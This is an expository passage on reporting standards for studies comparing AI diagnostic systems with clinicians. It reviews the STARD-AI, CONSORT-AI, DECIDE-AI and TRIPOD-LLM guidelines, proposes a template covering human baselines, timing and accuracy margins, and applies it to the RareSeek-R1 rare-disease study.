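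In one of the first two randomised trials with published results, 350 children at eye clinics in China were assessed for cataracts by either an AI platform or senior consultants. The platform took 2.8 minutes to give a diagnosis and the consultants took 8.5, but the platform was right in 87% of cases and the consultants in 99%. The same platform had scored 98% in an earlier test that was not randomised. Combining that earlier accuracy with the later times would wrongly suggest that the platform nearly matched consultants in a third of the time.

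Later reviews give little sign that reporting has improved. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Using the same tool as Nagendran and colleagues, it rated 20 of the 30 (67%) at high risk of bias, compared with 72% in the older review. That difference could easily be due to chance. None of the 30 studies used a model to diagnose patients in real time.

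*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines the reporting in 246 radiology studies published between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 47 compared the model with human readers, and only 20 of those reported whether the readers were blinded. Of the 246, 68 gave the exact model version and 101 gave the full prompt. The share giving the full prompt fell from 52% to 30% after July 2024, when a guideline for language-model studies appeared online. The drop is poor evidence about the guideline's effect, because the later papers came out within about five months of it and their authors had probably done most of the work before it appeared.

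Reviews of narrower topics find similar problems. According to *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* (2025), most of the 27 studies it reviewed on optic nerve swelling fell short of a standard checklist for AI in medical imaging. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) write in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* that researchers report safety and workflow outcomes sparsely and inconsistently.

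Randomised trials have become more common. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) draws on a review of 41 trials of AI, though these were not limited to deep learning on images.

### What the guidelines require

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should contain, and the right one depends on the kind of study.

Most comparisons between AI systems and clinicians are studies of diagnostic accuracy. The guideline for these is *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Its items, listed in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, cover accuracy well. Researchers should report how they chose the threshold and whether they fixed it in advance, and tabulate the system's results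 against the reference standard. They should also describe the experience of the people who labelled the data and the expertise the system's users need.

No item requires researchers to report who the comparison clinicians were. An editor could treat the clinicians as a second diagnostic test and ask for as much detail about them as about the AI test, but a paper could satisfy the wording of every item without it. The only time interval researchers have to report is the one between the AI test and the reference standard.

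*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. The general checklist already requires enough detail about each group's treatment to allow replication, so a trial whose control patients are seen by clinicians working without AI has to describe that human baseline. The new items include the version of the algorithm, the expertise its users need and how its output contributed to decisions. Time per case and workload are not on the list, so a trial has to report them only if its researchers chose them as outcomes, as the MASAI researchers did with the number of screen readings.

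DECIDE-AI is for the stage in between, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, treat these clinicians as study participants, so a paper should describe them as well as the patients. They make a comparison group optional because such studies are usually too small to show which group does better, and because earlier data on clinicians without AI can often give an idea of the likely effect.

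The first draft of DECIDE-AI had two items on health economics. The developers dropped them after the experts consulted gave each a median importance score of 6 out of 9, the lowest of any item, and many commented that economics was a separate part of evaluation. That is sensible for a first small study, but CONSORT-AI does not require health economic information at the next stage either, so studies of a system can follow all three guidelines without reporting whether it saves work.

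The main recent guideline for studies of language models is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* and plan to keep updating. Suh and colleagues combined it with a shorter checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, to make their own list of key elements. These include the model's version, the date of use, the prompt, the number of attempts and the settings that control randomness, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The list also covers whether the study compared the model with human readers and whether those readers were blinded. It omits how long the readers or the model took, although a reasoning model's accuracy can depend on how long it runs.

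| | Description of the human baseline | Readers' time | Machine processing time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | No specific item | No | No | No |
| CONSORT-AI | Yes, if clinicians without AI are the control | No | No | Only if it is a trial outcome |
| DECIDE-AI | Optional | No | No | Changes to workflow, but not hours or costs |
| Key elements used by Suh and colleagues | Only whether there was one, and blinding | No | No | No |

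The largest gap is therefore time. The checklist for human baselines by Wei, Paskov and colleagues supplies much of what is missing from the first column, but it was written for AI evaluations in general, and medical researchers may not know of it.

Guidelines set a minimum, so researchers can report more. A paper that calls a system faster or more efficient should have to report the measurements behind that claim, but requiring every accuracy study to time its readers would be excessive.

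*Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation*, a project registered with the COMET Initiative, may close part of the gap. Its organisers consider accuracy measures necessary but insufficient, and plan to agree on a standard set of outcomes for reader studies by July 2028. They will consult patients, clinicians, regulators, hospital managers and others. Because the project covers clinicians who use AI, comparisons of AI alone with clinicians would still need a separate standard.

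### A short template

This template lists what a study comparing accuracy and speed should report in addition to the STARD-AI items, which include case selection and the reference standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | Number of clinicians, their specialties and experience, and how they were recruited; the information, tools and time they had; how many read each case |
| Operating points | Sensitivity and specificity for the system at a threshold fixed in advance, and for each clinician separately; the number of cases that only one side got wrong |
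| Time | The events that start and stop the clock, for both sides; mean, median and total time on the same cases; the hardware, and any checking or failed runs |
| Accuracy at stated times | The accuracy of the same answers that were timed; results at a second speed if the claim is about ability |
| Throughput, if claimed | Cases completed per hour by the whole service, the step that limits it, and clinician hours including false alarms |
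| Margin | The largest acceptable loss of accuracy, fixed in advance, with the reason for it and the confidence interval for the difference |
| Licensed sentence | One sentence that names the system, the clinicians, the cases and the measure, and claims nothing else |

The last item is the most useful for abstracts and press releases. For the cataract trial, the sentence could be: "In 350 children, the platform took a third as long as senior consultants to give a diagnosis, but was wrong in 13% of cases, compared with 1% for the consultants."

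If a study did not measure something, the paper can say so. Vasey and colleagues allow this in DECIDE-AI, where a paper can meet the item on users' learning curves by saying that the study did not examine them and explaining why.

### The template applied to RareSeek-R1

RareSeek-R1 is a language model for diagnosing rare diseases from patients' records. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), nine clinicians and the model read the same 110 records, which covered 12 rare neurological and metabolic diseases. The clinicians worked without references. Two weeks later, they read the records again with the model's suggestions. The table shows how often each put the right disease first:

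| | Alone | With the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Three junior clinicians | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Three mid-level clinicians | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Three senior clinicians | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| RareSeek-R1 | 47.3% | – |
| RareSeek-R1 with a medical database | 58.2% | – |

Compared with the template, the paper looks like this:

| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Nine clinicians at three levels of seniority; same records as the model; no references | Specialties, years of experience, recruitment, time allowed |
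| Operating points | Share of cases with the right disease first | Patients without a rare disease, and so any rate of false alarms |
| Time | Nothing | Reading time and the model's running time |
| Accuracy at stated times | Accuracy only | The time behind each score |
| Throughput | Not claimed | – |
| Margin | Nothing | A largest acceptable loss |

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the model performs "on par with experienced physicians". The comparison with senior clinicians relies on the version of the model that could look up diseases, genes and variants in a database, while the clinicians worked from memory. Without the database, the model performed about as well as the mid-level clinicians. Access to the database raised the model's score by 11 points, but nobody tested how much looking things up would have helped the clinicians. In the *Science* study of MAI-DxO, physicians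 with references scored 14 points higher than those without.

The sample is also too small to show that the model and the clinicians are equally accurate. With 110 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 58.2% runs from about 49% to 67%, and three people are a small sample of senior clinicians. A study testing a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points at this level of accuracy would need about 1,500 cases per side if the model and the clinicians judged separate cases, but fewer if they judged the same ones.

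Every group improved by at least 9 points with the model's suggestions, though some of that gain may come from seeing the records a second time. Junior clinicians still scored lower with the model's help (54.5%) than the model's first answers did alone (58.2%). Only the senior group, with help, clearly outscored the model.

The abstract also describes an approach that "shortens the diagnostic odyssey", the 4 to 8 years that patients with rare diseases wait on average for a diagnosis. This is a claim about turnaround time, which the study did not measure. The closest evidence comes from a separate test on 4,306 records, in which the model named the right disease first in 47.5% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone. However, doctors had recorded those complaints during hospital stays for which they documented the diagnosis. Testing whether the model would have recognised the disease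 years earlier would require following patients or using their earlier records.

The results support a more modest claim than the abstract's: "On the records of 110 patients with one of 12 rare diseases, RareSeek-R1 with a medical database put the right disease first in 58% of cases, as did three senior clinicians without references." A hospital can see from this wording that it should next check how its own doctors do with their usual references.

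### Slow studies and fast-changing models

A reasonable objection to full reporting is that a quick test of a current AI model is more useful than a thorough test of an obsolete one. Full reporting takes time and money, and models change within months. If nine clinicians each read 110 records, at an assumed 10 minutes per reading, one round of 990 readings takes 165 hours of their time. Developers may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears, as happened with the study of o1-preview on emergency patients.

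The objection that this is too expensive is strong against large new studies but weak against most of the template. Researchers already know how experienced their clinicians were, which threshold they used and when they started timing. Software that shows cases to readers can record times automatically. Adding clinicians, cases or a second reading speed is expensive, but a paper can leave these out if it also leaves out the claims that depend on them.

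Researchers can also reuse a human baseline. Clinicians' skills change much more slowly than models do, so if a study stores each clinician's answer and time for every case, later models can be tested on the same cases for little more than the cost of computing. If ten models are compared with the same baseline, the 165 hours come to 16.5 hours per model. A paired analysis requires the stored results for individual cases. A baseline eventually goes out of date, especially as more clinicians use AI at work.

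Other researchers can't reuse a study's cases unless they are shared, and few studies share them. Only 4 of the 81 studies in the 2020 review had public data, and the RareSeek-R1 records are available only in part and on request. Privacy is a good reason for caution, and published cases can also end up in a model's training data. An independent group can avoid both problems by keeping the cases private and running every system on them itself, much as researchers did with eight eye-screening systems in London.

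When researchers test many models on the same cases, the best score is partly luck. If 20 models each had a true accuracy of 58% and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 67% on 110 cases. That is as high as the senior clinicians scored with RareSeek-R1's help. A shared set therefore needs to be large, and researchers should confirm the winning model's accuracy on new cases.

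Researchers can make their claims in stages. A quick test on stored cases is enough to show that a model names the right diagnosis as often as certain clinicians did on those cases. A small study in a working clinic can then show how doctors use the system and what goes wrong. Researchers can wait for a trial before making claims about patients' health or a service's efficiency. When developers release a new version, they can rerun the first stage within days. If the new version does at least as well on the stored cases, the earlier trial is still useful evidence about the workflow, though less so if the new version presents its results differently or makes different mistakes.

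Even staged trials cannot keep up with every release, and some hospitals will adopt systems before the trials are complete. But skipping the later stages is risky even when the model stays the same, as the cataract platform's drop in accuracy shows.
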